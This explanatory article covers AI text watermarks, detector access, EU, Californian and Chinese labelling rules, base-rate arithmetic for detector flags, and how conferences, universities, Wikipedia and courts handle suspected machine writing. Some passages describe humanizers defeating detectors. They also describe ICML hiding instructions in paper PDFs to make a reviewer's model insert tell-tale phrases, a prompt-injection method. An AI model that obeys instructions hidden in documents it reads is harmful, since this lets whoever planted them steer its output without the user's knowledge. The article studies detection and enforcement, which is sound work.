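Anthropic said in its August post that it marks text everywhere because it had no durable way to limit the watermark to one region, and that it would keep looking at other approaches. Its policy goes further than EU law. Claude marks text for readers and writers who have nothing to do with Europe, and it marks translations and comments in code, which the Commission exempts.

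In October 2026, OpenAI announced that eligible text from ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex would carry a watermark in the EU "over the coming weeks", on both free and paid plans. Developers who use OpenAI's models through its API can switch the watermark on in any country, but it is off by default. Rijo notes that the company has not said which models the API option covers or what makes ChatGPT text eligible. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether a given text should have a watermark.

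Google started earliest and has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024. The Australian magazine Information Age reported in 2026 that most of the text Google's AI generates carries its SynthID watermark. Anthropic uses a version of the same method with its own key, so Google's detector cannot detect the watermark in Claude's text.

Less is known about the other large developers. Meta has published TextSeal2, and Mistral published Keyrings on 2 December, the day the transition for older systems ended, but the companies may not yet use these schemes in their chatbots. Microsoft has committed to marking and also resells models that carry other companies' watermarks. It is unclear what text watermarks, if any, xAI and the main Chinese developers use in the EU.

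### Who can check a text

A watermark is of little use to a reader who cannot test for it. Some business customers can also join Anthropic's private preview and check the output of their own products, but a teacher would have to go through a school or university that has applied for access. OpenAI decides on applications one at a time. Its detector shows only whether a text contains an OpenAI watermark, not information about the user or the conversation.

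These limits are hard to reconcile with the Commission's guidelines, under which the means of detection must be available to "the persons potentially exposed to the content", which seems to include any reader. Providers can reply that the guidelines are not binding and that there are risks of misread results and attacks, although a yes-or-no detector would add little to the risk of attacks. OpenAI already lets anyone check images and audio.

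### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act took effect in the same week as Article 50. It applies to AI systems that are accessible in the state and have more than a million monthly visitors or users. According to Barnes & Thornburg, it covers images, video and audio but not text. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. The law therefore doesn't help a Californian school identify machine-written essays, though some may carry Claude's mark because Anthropic applies it everywhere.

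The United States has no general federal law requiring people to disclose that a model wrote a text. The law can still punish particular kinds of deception, such as a company attributing reviews to customers who do not exist.

China requires labels that readers can see. Its Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, cover text from chatbots and writing tools. The provider must put a notice at the beginning or end of the text, at a suitable point within it, or in the interface around it. The provider must also add a hidden label to the metadata of generated files. The measures encourage watermarks but do not require them. People who post AI-generated content must declare it, and online platforms must look for the hidden labels and warn readers when they find one.

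Unlike a watermark, a visible notice needs no key or permission to read, but it is much easier to remove. A student could delete the notice from a field report, which would break the rules but leave nothing in the wording for a teacher to find. China's rules let a user ask for text without the visible notice, provided that the user accepts responsibility for labelling it and the provider keeps a log for at least six months. The EU's approach depends less on the honesty of the person who copies the text and more on access to a detector.

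### What users object to

The most common complaint is that a watermark makes the writing worse. In *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff calls this the precision problem, because a model should choose the word that fits best and a watermark adds another basis for the choice. Anthropic replies that its method only replaces one source of random numbers with another. It compares this to playing Monopoly with successive digits of pi instead of dice. The players would notice no difference, but someone who knew the starting digit could later tell that the game had used pi.

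The reply is convincing for a single answer, but the comparison works less well for many answers. If thousands of people started their games from the same digit, they would all get the same rolls. SynthID-Text has a mild form of this problem.

Other users worry that the mark could identify them. Anthropic states that the watermark contains nothing about the user, the organisation or the conversation, and that the key cannot reveal any of this. Under the guidelines, providers should also not process information about a text's creator for marking and detection. The remaining risk, as with searches of stored outputs, is that a test reveals a chatbot's help that the writer wanted to keep private.

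People who write their own texts have a stronger objection, since Axios reported that Claude's mark may show up in human writing that the chatbot only proofread, formatted or translated. Anthropic answered that proofreading leaves little or no signal, but that does not help people who have Claude translate their work. The detector cannot distinguish such a translation from an essay Claude wrote from scratch, although the law treats the two differently.

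ArentFox Schiff also objects that nobody can check the result independently, because only the provider has the key. A writer who disputes a finding has to trust the company that made it. OpenAI plans to release its watermarking technology as open source. Researchers could then study the method and its error rates, but they still couldn't repeat a test on a disputed text, because the company would have to keep its key secret.

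Providers have also had commercial reasons to hesitate. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI dropped an earlier plan for a text watermark after almost 30% of ChatGPT users in a company survey said they would use the chatbot less if it had one. Survey answers may not predict behavior, but no company wants to be the only one to risk losing users. A legal duty on all providers in the EU reduces that risk.

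Google signed the Code with different reservations. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, warned that too many overlapping labels and legal notices could confuse the people they are meant to help. This is a fair concern about visible labels on images and articles, but it hardly applies to text watermarks, which readers never see.

### Where unmarked text still comes from

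Because each provider has its own key, a teacher who wanted to rule out the main chatbots would need access to several detectors and have to run the report through each one. The Code gives providers until February 2027 to address this. They can do so by offering a standard way to query their detectors, adding a readable signpost that indicates which detector to use, running a shared detector, or using a comparable method. Puccetti had proposed a central service that first looks for signed metadata and then sends the text to every participating company.

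Such a service would save time, but it would also combine the companies' errors. If it queried ten detectors that each wrongly flagged 1% of human texts, and their errors were independent, 9.6% of human texts would be flagged by at least one detector. To keep the overall rate at 1%, each company would have to lower its false positive rate to about 0.1%, which would make it miss more of its own watermarked text.

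Open-weight models leave a larger gap. Article 50 applies to AI systems, such as a finished chatbot, but not to a model published on its own. Slaughter and May report that the first draft of the Code would have imposed duties on model developers who signed it, but the final version only encourages them to build in marks. A company that turns an open model into a public chatbot must mark the output, but people who run the same model privately can leave the watermark out. A developer could try to train the watermark into the model, but users can also retrain an open model, which might remove it.

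OpenAI's regional rollout leaves another gap. An article written with ChatGPT in the United States gets no watermark by default, but people in the EU can still read it. The guidelines exempt some foreign providers whose output reaches the EU by accident, but only if they have not put the system on the EU market, and ChatGPT has been on that market for years. Regulators, or eventually the Court of Justice, will have to decide whether OpenAI must also mark text that is generated outside the EU but read inside it.

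## What institutions can conclude from a flag

Much machine-written text carries no watermark or signed record, so a teacher or editor often has only a style-based detector's flag to go on. How much a flag proves depends on the detector's error rates and on what share of the texts it checks is machine-written.

Suppose a university runs 1,000 essays through a detector, and a chatbot wrote 100 of them. The detector catches 90% of the machine-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of the 900 human ones. That makes 90 correct flags and 9 false ones, so 91% of the flags are correct. If a chatbot had written only 10 of the essays, the detector would flag 9 of them and about 10 human ones, so fewer than half of its flags would be correct.

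Now suppose that all 100 students who used a chatbot also used a humanizer, and the detector catches only 4% of their essays, as GPTZero did in Karr and colleagues' test. The honest students' essays have not changed, so the detector still flags nine of them. Only 4 of its 13 flags, or 31%, are correct.

| Machine-written essays that students humanized | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
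|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 90 | 9 | 91% |
| 50 of 100 | 47 | 9 | 84% |
| 90 of 100 | About 13 | 9 | 58% |
| 100 of 100 | 4 | 9 | 31% |

Evasion makes each remaining accusation less reliable, even though the false positive rate is 1% in every row. The university would see only that the number of flags had fallen, and might conclude that fewer students were cheating.

With a false positive rate of 1%, the chance that a flagged student is innocent is therefore 9% in the first row and 69% in the last, not 1%. The rate is also an average. It may be higher for students who had a chatbot polish their own drafts, and for those who write in a second language, whom early detectors flagged far too often.

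### Estimating the share in a whole collection

A university can estimate how common machine writing is without judging any individual student. In the first example, the detector flags 9.9% of the essays. It would flag 1% if people had written them all and 90% if a chatbot had. The observed figure is a tenth of the way from 1% to 90%, so the estimated machine-written share is 10%, which matches the true share. The nine false flags don't distort the estimate because the university can predict how many there will be without knowing which essays they are.

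Evasion makes this estimate unreliable too. If every machine-written essay is humanized, the detector flags 1.3% of the collection, and the same calculation gives a machine-written share of only 0.3%.

Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, estimated the share without classifying any text. They treated a collection as a mixture

(1 − α)P + αQ

where P describes how people write, Q describes how a model writes, and α is the machine-written share. They applied this to peer reviews, the reports in which researchers assess each other's papers, in four steps:

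1. They collected reviews from before ChatGPT and had a model write reviews of the same papers from the conference's instructions.
2. For every adjective, they measured the share of human sentences and the share of machine sentences that contained it.
3. They tested the method on artificial collections with known machine-written shares between 0% and 25%.
4. They found the value of α that made the adjectives in the real reviews most probable.

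In the tests, the estimates were within 2.4 percentage points of the true share. The table shows the results for four conferences on machine learning and language processing.

| Conference | Last reviews before ChatGPT | First reviews after it |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 1.6% | 10.6% |
| NeurIPS | 1.9% | 9.1% |
| CoRL | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| EMNLP | No data | 16.9% |

Reviews for 15 Nature journals showed no significant increase. The percentages refer to sentences that a model wrote or substantially changed, and simple proofreading hardly affected them. They would also include paragraphs that ChatGPT wrote from a reviewer's own list of criticisms, so they don't show how many reviewers left the judgment to a model.

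These estimates describe reviews from 2023, and repeating the method today with the same word frequencies would give misleading results. Suppose "commendable" appears in 0.1% of sentences written by people and 3.1% of those in the machine-written samples. If it appears in 0.4% of sentences in a new collection, the estimated machine-written share, α, is (0.4 − 0.1)/(3.1 − 0.1), or 10%. Now suppose a newer model uses the word in only 1.1% of its sentences but writes 30% of a later collection. The word still appears in 0.4% of sentences (0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 1.1%), so the estimate stays at 10% even though the machine-written share has tripled.

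α, the estimated share of machine-written text, will be too low if models use a telltale word less than they used to, and too high if people adopt the word themselves. If human use rose from 0.1% to 0.2%, the estimate would be 3.3% even with no machine writing. The real method uses many adjectives, so a change in one matters less, but developers may remove many tells at once.

Liang and colleagues advise choosing the model that people most likely used, and they list changes in word frequencies as a source of error. Researchers can update Q, the distribution for AI-generated text, by generating new samples. Updating P, the distribution for human-written text, is much harder because they can no longer assume that people wrote recent text without AI help.

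### How many ICLR reviews were machine-written

The best-known later figure comes from the company that makes the detector Pangram. In *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, Emi (2025) ran a version of the detector on every review for ICLR 2026. It classified 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully machine-written and detected some sign of AI in more than half. As a check, Emi ran it on the reviews from 2022, and it classified none as fully machine-written.

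That check could not show how reviews that people wrote and a model polished would be labelled. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, using human reviews from 2017 or earlier. Pangram labelled as AI 98.3% of fully generated reviews, 3.1% of human reviews polished by a model, and none of the untouched human reviews. The researchers warn that the 21% probably includes reviews with only partial AI involvement.

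Simple polishing can't account for much of the 21%, though. Even if reviewers had polished all the other reviews with a model, those rates would imply that about 19% were fully generated. A larger uncertainty comes from reviewers who supplied the main points and let a model write the text. When the prompt did not tell a model asked only to polish a review to preserve its content, or the reviewer also uploaded the paper, the model sometimes added new criticisms, and detectors labelled the result as AI much more often.

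*Sem-Detect* (Duarte, Tufts and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses what a review says as well as how it is written. The detector compares each criticism with those in several machine-written reviews of the same paper, because models tend to raise the same points and people raise more varied ones. In a test with only human and fully machine-written reviews, it caught 76% of the machine-written ones at a false positive rate of 0.1%. EditLens, the model Emi had used, caught 61%, but both figures have wide margins of error. When the researchers added human reviews that a model had polished, their detector mistook fewer than 3.5% of the polished reviews for machine-written ones. They had told the model to keep every judgment and add nothing, so the rate could be higher for reviews that people polish less carefully.

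A conference can also measure the loss of independent opinions directly. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) found that the overlap between criticisms of the same paper rose by 9 to 10 percentage points from ICLR 2026 to ICLR 2027, after a rise of 2.5 to 4.1 points the year before. This measure does not depend on any tell, so rewording a review should hardly affect it, but the measure can't establish why reviewers increasingly make the same points.

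### Universities

Universities mainly care whether students did the work and learned from it. A correct flag is not enough to settle this, because a student may have done all the research and let a chatbot write it up. Drafts and a conversation about the essay are better evidence of the student's own effort than a watermark.

Some universities decided early that the risk of false accusations was too high. In August 2023, Vanderbilt University switched off the AI detector made by Turnitin, which sells plagiarism-detection software to schools. The university pointed out that even a 1% false positive rate would have meant about 750 false flags among the 75,000 papers it had submitted the year before.

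Adelphi University in New York used the same company's detector on an essay about Christianity and Islam by a student, Orion Newby. The essay received an AI score of 100%, according to the law firm Steptoe. The university held a hearing, recorded a violation and rejected Newby's appeal, and he sued. Judge Marber annulled the decision in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026). Newsday quotes the judge's ruling that the university's finding was "without valid basis and devoid of reason".

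The ruling against Adelphi is unusual because American courts have rarely overturned schools' decisions on academic integrity, according to Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* (2026). It doesn't forbid detectors. According to the law firm LCW, the court found that Adelphi's decision lacked a rational basis and that the university had not substantially followed its own procedures. LCW advises schools to assign any appeal to someone who was not involved in the original decision.

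Students can also win without a lawsuit. A student at the University of Houston-Downtown had an F for alleged AI use overturned on appeal (Wallace, 2026, *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments*).

### Journals and conferences

The organisers of three large machine-learning conferences used quite different evidence in 2026. ICML banned some reviewers from using language models and allowed others to use them for understanding papers and polishing text. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers enforced the ban. They hid instructions in each PDF telling a model to include two phrases, chosen at random from a list of 170,000, in its review. A reviewer who uploaded the paper and pasted in the chatbot's answer would probably submit both phrases.

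The organisers found the phrases in 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use a model. A person checked every case, and the organisers rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of these reviewers. The chance of even one false match among all the reviews under the ban was about 1 in 10,000, so almost every flag must have been correct, no matter how few reviewers broke the rule. But a match shows only that the reviewer used a model at some point, not whether the opinion in the review is the reviewer's own.

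The hidden phrases also missed most violations. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers found the phrases in about 1.5% of reviews under the ban. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a model anyway.

NeurIPS relied on Pangram for its position papers, which argue for a point of view. Its rules allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. The organisers had the detector judge each paper in sections of about 100 words, and rejected 178 papers, 18.4% of the total:

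- 77 papers had at least 90% of their sections flagged.
- 79 had at least 80% flagged, along with other grounds for suspicion, such as an author who had submitted several papers alone.
- 22 had at least 50% flagged, although their authors had denied using AI or had not answered the question.

Another 123 papers had between 80% and 90% of their sections flagged. Their authors could avoid rejection by providing a version history from before and after they used AI, and showing that the AI had added no new substance.

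High thresholds protect authors who only polished their text. If the detector wrongly flags 3% of polished sections and these errors are independent, it will almost never flag half of a paper. Saha and colleagues caution that the errors may not be independent, since one author's style could trigger flags throughout a paper. The organisers' own checks were small. Pangram gave none of 159 papers from a 2022 conference a score of 50% or more, but that is compatible with a true rate of almost 2%, or 18 papers in a group the size of this one. The organisers tested permitted kinds of editing on only ten passages.

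ICLR ran two detectors on more than 75,000 reviews and told the senior researchers in charge of each paper which reviews both detectors had flagged as entirely machine-written. These researchers treated the flag as one possible sign of a poor review. The organisers also searched the papers for references to publications that do not exist. The search program made many mistakes, for example when authors had translated a foreign title, so the organisers rejected a paper only after at least three people had checked it.

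For reviews, the main concerns are effort and independent judgment. The rule on model use hardly affected ICML's acceptance rate. When Kim and colleagues randomly moved papers to the ban on model use, ICML accepted 27.0% of them, compared with 26.5% under the permissive rule. But many reviewers ignored their assigned rule, and similar acceptance rates don't show that the reviews were equally good. For papers, the NeurIPS organisers worried about volume and accuracy, because authors can quickly generate a polished argument and leave reviewers to check whether it is sound. A version history addresses this better than a watermark, because the history can show whether the ideas existed before the model's text.

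### Wikipedia

Wikipedia's volunteers face a similar imbalance, because a chatbot can produce an article in a minute but someone then has to look up every reference. In August 2025, the English edition began letting editors nominate suspected machine-written articles for speedy deletion, which skips the usual discussion of about a week. Clear cases include articles with invented sources or a chatbot's remarks to its user still in the text.

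In March 2026, the editors prohibited using language models to write or rewrite articles, except to copy-edit one's own writing or translate articles from other language editions. Since September, the editing software has warned people who paste in text that contains a chatbot's metadata.

The main concerns here are accuracy and volume. Provenance evidence could help volunteers decide what to check first, and the paste warning is a simple example. But such evidence doesn't show whether an article is true.

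### Courts and public consultations

A court in Dubai reached the opposite result from the New York court. Ali reports in *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master's programme* that the Dubai court upheld a student's dismissal over a thesis written with AI, citing fabricated references and academic misconduct. The cases differ in law and many other details, but a court can assess a fabricated reference much more easily than a detector's score. Anyone can look for the publication, and an innocent student can answer the accusation by producing it.

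The same applies to court filings. A judge needs to know whether the cited cases exist and support the argument, and a watermark can't show that.

In a public consultation, the main concern is volume. If a ministry receives 500 letters against a new road, it needs to know whether they come from 500 residents or from one person with a chatbot. Watermarks could mislead the ministry, because some residents may have used a chatbot to translate a sincere complaint. Personhood credentials would address the problem more directly.

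### Comparing the responses

Institutions can act on flags quickly and cheaply, even for thousands of texts, and supporters argue that doing so also prevents abuse. Emi, who has a commercial interest in detection, urges conferences to adopt detectors for this reason. The ICML experiment provides some support for this argument. The organisers randomly assigned reviewers willing to follow either rule to the ban or the permissive rule. Pangram classified 48.2% of these reviewers' reviews as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the permissive rule.

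The organisers enforced the ban with hidden phrases, not a style-based detector, and the permissive rule allowed polishing, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the difference shows that people respond to a rule even when many violations go unpunished. Detectors probably also deter students who would otherwise paste in a chatbot's answer without thinking. To avoid detection, students need another tool, which may introduce errors.

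Successful deterrence, however, makes the remaining flags less reliable. Suppose half of the 100 students in the first example write their own essays because of the detector, and the other half use a humanizer. The detector now flags 2 machine-written essays and 9 or 10 human ones, so fewer than one in five flags is correct. The university may have good reason to keep the detector as a deterrent, but it can't treat a flag as proof.

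Disclosure rules allow useful help and make the writer responsible for the result. ICLR required people to disclose any use of a language model, and the law requires disclosure for some published texts. A false statement can also become evidence, as it did for some of the rejected NeurIPS papers. But the rules rely on honesty, so they miss people who hide their use. If teachers mark down disclosed use that the rules allow, students will soon stop disclosing it. Writers may also be unsure what the rules allow. At ICML, 36.5% of the surveyed reviewers under the permissive rule reported at least one use that it prohibited.

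Institutions can check a text's content and sources without deciding who or what wrote it. In November 2025, ICLR said it would use detectors to find papers worth checking but would act only on concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references. This approach holds everyone to the same standard and does not penalize writers for their style. But checking takes a lot of work, and a careful student can still submit a chatbot's essay with accurate facts and real sources. That may be acceptable for an encyclopedia or a court, where accuracy matters most, but it defeats the purpose of an essay meant to teach writing.

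Institutions can also change the task so that people gain less from secretly using a model to write. The AI conference AAAI had a model write an official review of each paper in addition to the human reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that the model finished in less than 24 hours, and that people who answered an optional survey preferred its reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy. The model also misread some equations and tables and had trouble judging which problems mattered most. When reviewers already have the model's review, one who submits another chatbot's opinion adds little, and the others can concentrate on what the model missed, though there is a risk that they may simply agree with its review.

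A university could have students write under supervision or explain their essays in person. This tests their understanding directly, and it works just as well when a submitted essay has been through a humanizer or came from a model that doesn't watermark its text. But supervised writing leaves little time for research, and an interview may disadvantage students who are nervous or speak in a second language. Interviewing 1,000 students for ten minutes each would take about 167 hours.

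Interviewing only the 99 students flagged in the first example would take about 17 hours and give the nine innocent ones a chance to show their drafts. If all the students who used a chatbot had also used a humanizer, the university would interview 13 students, nine of whom had written their own essays, and would miss the other 96 who had used a chatbot.
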